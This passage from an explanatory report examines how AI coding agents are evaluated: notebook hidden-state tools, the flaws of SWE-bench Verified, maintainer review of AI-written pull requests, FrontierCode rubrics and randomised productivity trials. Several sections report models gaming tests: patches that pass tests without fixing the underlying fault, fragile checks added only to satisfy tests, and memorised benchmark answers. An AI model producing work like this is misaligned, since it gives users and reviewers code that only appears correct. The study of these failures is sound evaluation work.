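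None of these benchmarks isolates the problem in the price list. A direct test would plant silent errors caused by repeated runs or leftover variables in running notebooks, then compare how the same agent does with the file alone and with both the file and the kernel.

### Inspect the state or keep it in order

An agent that inspects the kernel has to discover hidden state. A notebook can also prevent hidden state by ensuring that the visible cells determine the program's state.

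de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026), in *Plainbook*, take this approach in a notebook for people who don't write code. The user describes each step in ordinary language, and a model writes the code. Each cell always starts from the state that the previous cell left. To avoid rerunning everything, the kernel saves a checkpoint, a copy of the variables, after every cell. In Plainbook, running the price cell again would leave the chocolates at $12. Deleting the fee cell would invalidate everything below it, and the later cells would run without `fee`.

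The model receives the earlier descriptions and code, the variables' types and the names of table columns. It doesn't receive the variables' values, which might be confidential, and the user decides whether to share outputs. de Alfaro and colleagues say that the code seems to make up for the missing values in practice. The CRANE-LLM results give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-5 benefited most from values when it predicted crashes. Plainbook's developers describe a trial on a university committee's data as successful, but the tool has had no controlled evaluation.

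Plainbook's checkpoints cover only Python's variables, so if a cell adds a student to a database and the user runs it twice, the database will contain two new students. Open files cause similar problems. Plainbook also rewrites the code of every later cell when the user changes an early description, which is slow and usually unnecessary.

Marimo, another notebook program, works out which cells depend on which variables. It reruns the affected cells after a change and removes a variable when the user deletes the cell that created it. That would solve the problem with `fee`, but Freund and colleagues report that marimo doesn't track changes made inside an existing table, such as the one the price cell makes.

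Their own tool, FlowBook, lets users run cells in any order but blocks a run that could make the results depend on that order. It would stop the price cell the first time, because the cell reads and overwrites the same column. The analyst could fix this by writing the result to a new column:

`prices["new_price"] = prices["price"] * 1.2`

This cell gives $12 no matter how many times it runs, and the old price is still in the table. An AI agent given FlowBook repaired all 203 flagged Kaggle cells with small edits. The checks added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell.

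| Problem | Agent inspects the kernel | Notebook enforces order |
|---|---|---|
| The price cell ran twice | Can find the error if it compares the values with the original file | Prevents it, if the tool tracks changes inside tables |
| A deleted cell left `fee` behind | Can see the variable | Removes it or marks the affected cells as out of date |
| A model trained on 58 columns receives 53 | Can spot the mismatch before the cell runs | Doesn't help |
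| A cell adds a row to a database | Could check the database, with permission | A second run may still add a second row |
| The tables contain customers' details | May send them to the model | The assistant can work without seeing them |

The two approaches work well together because enforcing order makes the file a reliable record of how the variables got their values, while inspection supplies facts about the data that the file doesn't contain. In an ordinary Jupyter notebook, the analyst can get much of the first benefit by restarting the kernel and running every cell from the top before trusting the new prices. This takes seconds with a small price list but can take hours if the notebook loads a large dataset or trains a model, which is why people run cells out of order.

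## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept: expert review

Suppose an agent fixes the online shop's cart total without opening `money.py`. According to the issue, each line should round half a cent up, so the agent writes its own `round_half_up` function in `cart.py`. A 25-cent sweet at half price now costs 13 cents, and every test passes. But the shop now has two functions that do the same job, and if the team later changes the rule in `money.py`, its carts and invoices will round differently. A maintainer would probably ask the agent to delete the new function and call `normalize_amount`.

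This change would have received full marks on the best-known coding benchmarks of the early 2020s, which checked only whether code passed tests. In 2026, two projects asked maintainers what they would accept.

### From single functions to real issues

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short Python problems. Each one gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. OpenAI's model at the time solved 29% of the problems in one try, and by 2024 the leading models solved more than 90%. The problems have no surrounding project, so HumanEval doesn't measure whether a model duplicates an existing helper function or breaks a project's conventions.

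SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 real open-source Python projects. More than half come from two of them, Django (850) and the mathematics library SymPy (386), according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. If the online shop were in it, a problem would go like this:

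1. The benchmark's makers find an issue that the team has already resolved, such as "Half-price sweets cost 12 cents instead of 13", and the pull request that resolved it.
2. They restore the repository to its state before the fix.
3. They collect tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone fixes the issue, such as a test that the sweet costs 13 cents. They add regression tests, which pass both before and after, such as a test that an empty cart costs nothing.
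4. The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and changes the code.
5. The grading software runs all the tests. The model gets credit only if every one passes.

Evaluators also have to stop the model from looking up the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cuts off network access and deletes the repository's later history, which contains the human fix.

Some of the original problems were unfair to models. The issue could be too vague, or a test could fail because of the installed version of Python. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three developers reviewing each one, and kept 500. Companies then routinely reported their scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, when they released a model.

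### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

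In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One issue was a request to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. A correct solution without that function fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests covered work that the issue didn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, but the model receives a description of only one.

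Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

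The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the whole set, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI once estimated. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 84%. That left little room above 80.9%, and a model could make further gains just by memorizing more of the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer signs of memorized answers. But better problems and cleaner tests would still measure only whether the code works, so the shop's second rounding function, which works, would pass.

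### METR's maintainer study

In a March study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

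The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally do, and decided whether to accept each change or request revisions. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written any of the changes. It told them to ignore missing tests because it hadn't asked the agents to write proper ones, so in that respect the review was more lenient toward the AI-written code than a real one would be.

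If a change failed the automatic tests, METR assumed that a maintainer would refuse it too. To check this, the maintainers looked at 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had turned away a valid fix. (OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it looked only at problems that a strong model often failed.)

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

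### How the adjustment works

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the ones they rejected were close. Reviewers evidently disagree about finishing touches, so METR treated 68% as the score of a good human contributor and divided each model's acceptance rate by it.

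METR's results with and without the adjustment imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| Measure | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| The change passed the automatic tests | 58% |
| Maintainers accepted the change | 23% |
| Acceptance after the adjustment (23 ÷ 0.68) | 34% |

The gap is therefore 24 points with the adjustment (58 − 34) and 35 points without it (58 − 23). The test score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

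Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept a bad one, the true share of good AI-written changes is below 34%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty. If the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the gap between passing tests and being merged would still be large, at about 16 points.

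The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its code and about eight minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. Still, a horizon based on automatic grading could be several times longer than one based on whether people would merge the code.

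It's less clear whether the gap is growing. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance did, but chance could explain the difference. The difference fell to about four points a year when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. METR used three categories, and the shop examples here are invented.

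| Reason | What it means | Example in the online shop | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs | The cart rounds the total, not each line | Understanding the request or editing |
| Breaks other code | The change damages something unrelated | The agent alters `normalize_amount` to suit the cart, and old invoices change | Testing |
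| Code quality | The code is wordy or ignores the project's standards | The agent writes a second rounding function | Fitting conventions |

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many fewer of its changes failed the tests and more were rejected only for poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best of Anthropic's models but was much weaker than them on quality.

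Rejections for faults in core functionality are the most worrying, because the code had passed tests written for that issue and a team that relied on tests alone would have shipped the bug.

The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and today's models are several generations newer. All the code came from one scaffold and three Python projects, and the fixes were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. The maintainers judged old issues without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. They may also have recognized some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. The biggest limitation is that each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR says it doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems.

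### FrontierCode: maintainers write the criteria in advance

Paying maintainers to read every change from every new model would be slow and expensive. Instead, they can write down once what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that takes this approach. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from 36 projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Lu and Pan's employer, Cognition, has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and, according to its research page, also trains coding models.

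The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, similar to those in an AGENTS.md file. A rubric, or list of criteria, covers several aspects of the result.

| What the rubric checks | How |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs tests that the agent hasn't seen |
| Does the project still build, work and meet its formatting rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
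| Are the agent's tests any good? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model reviews it against written instructions |

For some tasks, a language model also adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because nothing in it is named `get_annotation`. To test a rubric, the task's author tries to get a passing score with bad code, as a lazy programmer might. The author also writes a valid but unusual solution to check that it passes.

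Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Suppose a rubric for the shopping cart gives 40% of the weight to correct prices, 20% to leaving unrelated files alone, 25% to readable code and 15% to good comments. The first two are blockers. A solution that is hard to read but otherwise fine scores 75%. If it also edits an unrelated file, it scores zero, even though the cart works.

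The published FrontierCode score averages several attempts. If three out of five attempts score 75% each and the other two score zero, the average is 45%, but 60% of the attempts cleared every blocker. By the rubric's standard, the share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score and usually higher.

"Would be merged" here means that the code meets criteria a maintainer wrote beforehand. No maintainer reads the finished code, and a language model judges some of the criteria, so the result depends partly on the model judging them correctly. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark passes wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

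### A warning message that worked

One of the tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wanted a new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that would add the prefix "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the output stream for error messages. The agent had to write the helper and use it for every warning in the project.

Some warnings run over several lines. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the helper, as in this simplified version:

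```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Most users should not do this.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Most users should not do this.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error. Both versions print the same text in the same place, so testing the program's output doesn't reveal the difference. But the agent's version uses the `LOG_WARNING()` helper only for the first line of the warning. If a developer later changes the helper to write to a file, that line will go to the file and the others will still appear on the screen. This is a blocker under the rubric, and the solution scores zero.

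The agent understood the main request, found the warnings and made edits that worked, but its code didn't fit the project's design and so would have failed review. Better search wouldn't have helped, because the agent had just written the helper itself and already had all the context it needed.

The agent's mistake is partly understandable, because the task requires using the helper for every warning message, and someone could reasonably think that one call per message is enough. But an experienced contributor would probably see why the maintainer wanted the helper, and FrontierCode is meant to test for that kind of inference.

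### Scores in late 2026

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), announced on October 27, is a harder version of FrontierCode. It draws on 55% more repositories than the original, includes security fixes and work on speed, and has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

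| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score at launch |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

With the scoring described above, at least 45% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker.

These scores can't be compared with those from earlier versions to measure progress, because they depend heavily on which tasks are included. On the original benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

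The standard may also be higher than the one human contributors face. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle problems in the merged code, including a security hole in one case. So a model can lose points for a flaw that a maintainer overlooked. Scores for human developers on the same tasks would show how demanding the rubrics are, but the original announcement gives scores only for models.

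Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page is labelled "Not enough info". SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, came sixth out of eight, which is mildly reassuring.

### Would a second draft fix it?

When a maintainer rejects an agent's code, the agent may be unable to write acceptable code, or it may just need the review comments that human contributors normally get. The warning message looks like the second case. A maintainer could write "please send the whole message through `LOG_WARNING()`", and the agent would very likely get it right the next time. A comment would very likely fix the shop's second rounding function too.

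METR's comparison is also uneven because it set agents' first drafts against human changes that the projects had already merged, which included any revisions the original reviewers had asked for. Human first drafts would presumably have done worse than 68%.

But comments can't explain everything. FrontierCode gives agents the project's guidelines at the start, and even the top model at the launch of version 2.0 scored less than half the points. Dang and colleagues found that agents broke about a third of the applicable rules even with a list of them available. More importantly, a reviewer can only comment on a problem that somebody has noticed. If an agent fixes a bug in one place but leaves it in another that the reviewer doesn't know about, both the agent and the reviewer will consider the job done.

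In one study of security fixes, models still wrote flawed patches when they had a chance to revise them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. In some runs the models wrote a single patch, in others they could revise it with the help of an automatic checker, and in others they explored freely. Across all the runs, few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault. However, these cases were unusually hard, and an automatic checker is a poor substitute for a maintainer who explains what is wrong.

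In a March benchmark of long, iterative tasks, quality problems accumulated as agents kept working on the same code (*SlopCodeBench*, 2026).

It seems likely that many rejections for style and conventions would disappear after a reviewer's comment or two, while rejections for wrong or incomplete behavior reflect a real weakness, at least in the models these studies tested. To help settle this, METR suggests letting agents and people revise their work in response to review and comparing how long each takes to reach a finished change.

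Such an experiment should also count the reviewer's time. A maintainer might need 20 minutes to discover that `cart.py` has its own rounding function, and another minute to ask for its removal. Even if the agent's second draft is perfect, the maintainer has spent 21 minutes on the first and has to read the code again. In a firm where changes already wait days for review, this could take more time than the agent saved by writing the code quickly.

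## Randomised trials of how long developers take

To find out whether an agent saves time, researchers have to time the whole job, including prompting, waiting, checking and revising, and compare that with how long it would have taken without AI. A developer who repeats a job already knows how to do it, so researchers compare different people or different tasks, choosing at random which ones get AI.

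### Randomising people or tasks

Suppose developers at a software shop log their tasks for a month, and the tasks they did with an agent took half as long as the others. The agent may have doubled their speed, or they may have given it the short, well-described tasks and kept the awkward ones for themselves. In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides which tasks are done with the agent, so the developers can't make that choice.

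When researchers randomise people, each participant works either with or without AI throughout, so nobody has to keep switching habits. But this design needs many participants, because programmers differ a lot in speed and a few slow people in one group can shift its average.

When researchers randomise tasks, every developer does some tasks with AI and some without. Differences in skill then mostly cancel out, so a trial needs far fewer people. The drawback is that developers who put a task on the list know they may have to do it without AI. This doesn't seem to have been much of a problem in early 2025, but a year later it was serious enough to make the results unreliable.

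### A small web server in 2022

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early randomised trial. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else they liked, including web search. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript, and faster work earned more, from $20 up to $160.

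Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). That is about 2.3 times the speed, though people usually quote the result as "55.8% faster".

The task needed almost no project context, because nearly everything relevant was in the file on screen. A comment at the top of that file listed what the server had to do, such as returning the code 404 when a page didn't exist. The server only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, without handling network traffic. Participants also got a skeleton of the program and 12 tests they could read. The rules for web requests are a public standard, and a model's training data would have included plenty of web servers.

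The Copilot of 2022 could read only the current file, but it missed nothing important here because the task had no `normalize_amount` to find in another file, no house style to follow and no maintainer to satisfy. The result is good evidence that early autocomplete could save a lot of time on a small, self-contained program, but weak evidence about work on an existing one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied neither large collaborative projects nor the quality of the code. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

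### METR's 2025 trial

METR randomised tasks in almost the opposite setting. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large, well-known open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

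Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed a real issue that they wanted to work on anyway. They had to split up anything they expected to take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
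5. They made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported their total time.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they couldn't use any generative AI, including autocomplete that uses a language model.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

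Becker and colleagues got this figure from a regression, which estimates the effect of AI while allowing for how hard each task looked beforehand:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, made before the coin flip, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time.

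The forecast matters because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers expected those tasks to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. Dividing the AI group's average time by the other group's, without adjusting for this difference, would have given a slowdown of 34%.

The trial covered more of a software task than Peng and colleagues' did. Developers had to find the relevant code, follow the project's conventions and get through review. Revisions after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra time with AI therefore came before any reviewer saw the code.

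### What the developers thought had happened

The developers expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still thought it had. Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted larger savings. The table converts all the estimates to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
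| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

Developers took about 56% longer than they had forecast, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. After doing the work, they still estimated a 20% saving, although AI had slowed them down.

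The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. They seem to have judged reasonably well which tasks AI would help with more, but not whether it helped overall.

Participants in Peng and colleagues' trial, by contrast, underestimated Copilot's benefit. They guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured figure. Survey results are therefore hard to correct, because we can't assume that developers always exaggerate by a similar amount.

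Developers may have thought AI made them faster because working with it felt easier. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share prompting, waiting for answers and checking them, and slightly more time doing nothing visible. Several said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer could sensibly choose a slower method because it's less tiring, but may also remember it as faster.

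### Large projects and unwritten knowledge

A slowdown is odd because developers could always decline to use AI, and presumably would stop using it if they noticed it was wasting their time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

Overconfidence in AI, one of the five factors, explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. Two others concern the information available to the model. The projects were large, and developers said AI performed worse in large, complicated code. One said it made strange changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove.

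Much of what developers knew about these projects wasn't written down either. One complained that the AI "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits" and compared it to a new contributor. Another said the team knows what data the program will have to handle, so it keeps a particular line for an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model lacks that information and may delete the line. The shop's rule about old invoices is the same kind of knowledge, and an agent can follow it only if somebody has written it down.

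The other two factors were the developers' familiarity with their projects and the tools' unreliability. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, where they needed little help, but it could be very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another was pleased that Cursor found a test helper function they hadn't known existed. The shop's agent needs to find `normalize_amount` in the same way.

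Developers lost time on unreliable suggestions even when they discarded them. They accepted fewer than 44% of what Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then deleted everything and started again by hand.

These explanations are plausible and match what benchmarks show about finding code and following conventions. But they come from interviews and from splitting 246 tasks into small groups. The trial didn't randomise project size or how well developers knew the project, so it can't show how much of the slowdown either one caused.

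### Objections to the 2025 trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. The lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, and the interval widens somewhat if the analysis also accounts for which developers happened to take part. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, treats the trial as one of many that researchers might run on different groups. If the results of such trials varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do, the result of a new one could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The reanalysis estimates a 66% to 79% probability of an average slowdown.

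That is a good reason not to apply the 19% to programmers in general, but it's a weaker objection to the finding about these developers, which held up under several checks. Becker and colleagues found a 25% slowdown using the length of the screen recordings and 24% using the times developers reported for the same tasks. Developers used AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks in the no-AI group.

A more popular objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Willison (2025) argued in a blog post that AI tools are much harder to learn than people expect, and that most participants were still learning during the trial. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI.

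That developer's result turned out to be weak evidence for the argument. After the paper came out, Becker and colleagues heard from a second participant, who said they had misreported their experience and had really used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this person down. When both developers are counted in the most experienced group, the group's estimated gain falls from about 25% to roughly zero. The slowdown also stayed about the same when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI.

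Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that participants in earlier trials had no more experience with their tools and still worked faster. Peng and colleagues' freelancers, for example, had watched a one-minute video. Rush also pointed out that heavy users of AI may have become worse at programming without it, so testing only them could increase the measured gain even if the tool were no better. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial can't rule out.

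Developers in the trial did most of the work in February and March 2025, mainly with models that were among the best available. Those models are now old, but that doesn't count against the trial. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) objects that the agent had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively instead of letting it work alone. Both points limit how long the result remains useful. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) likewise called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities" in one setting.

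### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Its design was almost the same as the first trial's, but it was larger, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. By this time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

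| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative figures mean the work took less time. Both of the new intervals include zero, so these numbers alone don't rule out that AI made no difference. It's surprising that the new developers gained less, because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where the explanations for the first result suggest AI should help more. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the difference could be due to chance.

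METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

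This is selection bias, meaning the tasks in the trial differ systematically from the ones researchers want to learn about. Suppose a developer at the online shop has five tasks this week. The times are invented.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Submitted to the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the cart's rounding | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| Find out why some refunds fail | 120 | 120 | Yes |
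| Add a field for gift messages | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Write tests for the checkout | 120 | 40 | No |
| Replace the old `report.py` | 240 | 80 | No |

With AI, the week's work takes 360 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 40%. But the developer is unwilling to write the tests or replace `report.py` by hand, so leaves both off the list. The three remaining tasks take 240 minutes with or without AI, so this developer's results in the trial suggest that AI saves no time.

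The coin flip can't fix this, because it happens after the developer has made the list. It still gives a fair estimate for the three submitted tasks, but they are the wrong tasks for estimating how much AI helps with the week's work.

Withholding tasks biases a whole trial less if most developers submit everything. If ten developers each have the same five tasks and four of them withhold the last two, the measured saving would be about 32% instead of 40%. METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, this calculation leaves out people who never signed up, who may have gained the most.

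METR had made the problem worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It lists several other faults:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest ones, the no-AI group would look faster than it was.
- Some started an agent and then worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken.
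- The finished work wasn't always comparable, because developers might write more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.
- Agents changed which tasks developers attempted in the first place.

Dropping tasks because of how the coin flip landed is a more basic problem than withholding tasks, since even the tasks that remain in the two groups no longer make a fair comparison.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. AI cut task time by about 6% over the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest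 gains in the data, which gave an overall saving of about 20%.

TFD calls this a rough exercise, not a best guess. The assumption may also be too cautious. If some of the missing tasks would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, the saving on them is 90%, far more than the average for any group in the data. The data don't show how common such tasks were.

### Two models on one fixed task

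If developers won't submit certain tasks, researchers can choose the task for them. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

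People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Every participant in this comparison had AI, so the result shows how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6, but not how much either helped compared with working without AI. The pilot is compatible with Opus 4.6 having either sped people up or slowed them down. If Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed on this task, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them by 19%, as the tools of early 2025 did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would have made them only about 1.5 times as fast.

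An advantage of leaving out a no-AI group is that the developers who refused to give up AI for the 2025 follow-up have much less reason to avoid the trial. Participants also can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, because they all do the same one.

But the pilot used only one task, which was well suited to AI. Anyone can time the script after each change to see whether it got faster. Such a task probably needs little unwritten knowledge about a project, and the script doesn't have to pass a maintainer's review. Peng and colleagues' web server task had the same weakness. The pilot suggests that models still make people substantially faster at this kind of work, though METR presented it mainly as a trial run of the method.

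### Why no trial gives a clean figure for today's tools

METR's first result is sound evidence about experienced developers working on large projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. It does not describe current tools, since agents can now finish jobs that would take a skilled person days. By February 2026, METR believed that AI was probably saving developers more time than a year earlier, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

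The obvious remedy is to randomise people instead of individual tasks. Participants couldn't withhold tasks from randomisation, but they would have to accept that they might work without AI for the whole trial, so even more AI enthusiasts might decline to take part. The trial would also need many more participants for the same precision. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to follow the rules and finish every task.

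*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a permanent set of about 50 tasks that engineers would repeat with each new generation of AI, with different engineers taking turns at each task. If tasks took an average of one hour with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. The plan is affordable because nobody does the tasks without AI, and the researchers only estimate how long that would take, for example 80 hours to write a simple program that runs JavaScript. Any error in those estimates would make the result less accurate, and the 2025 trial gives good reason to be wary of people's guesses about time.

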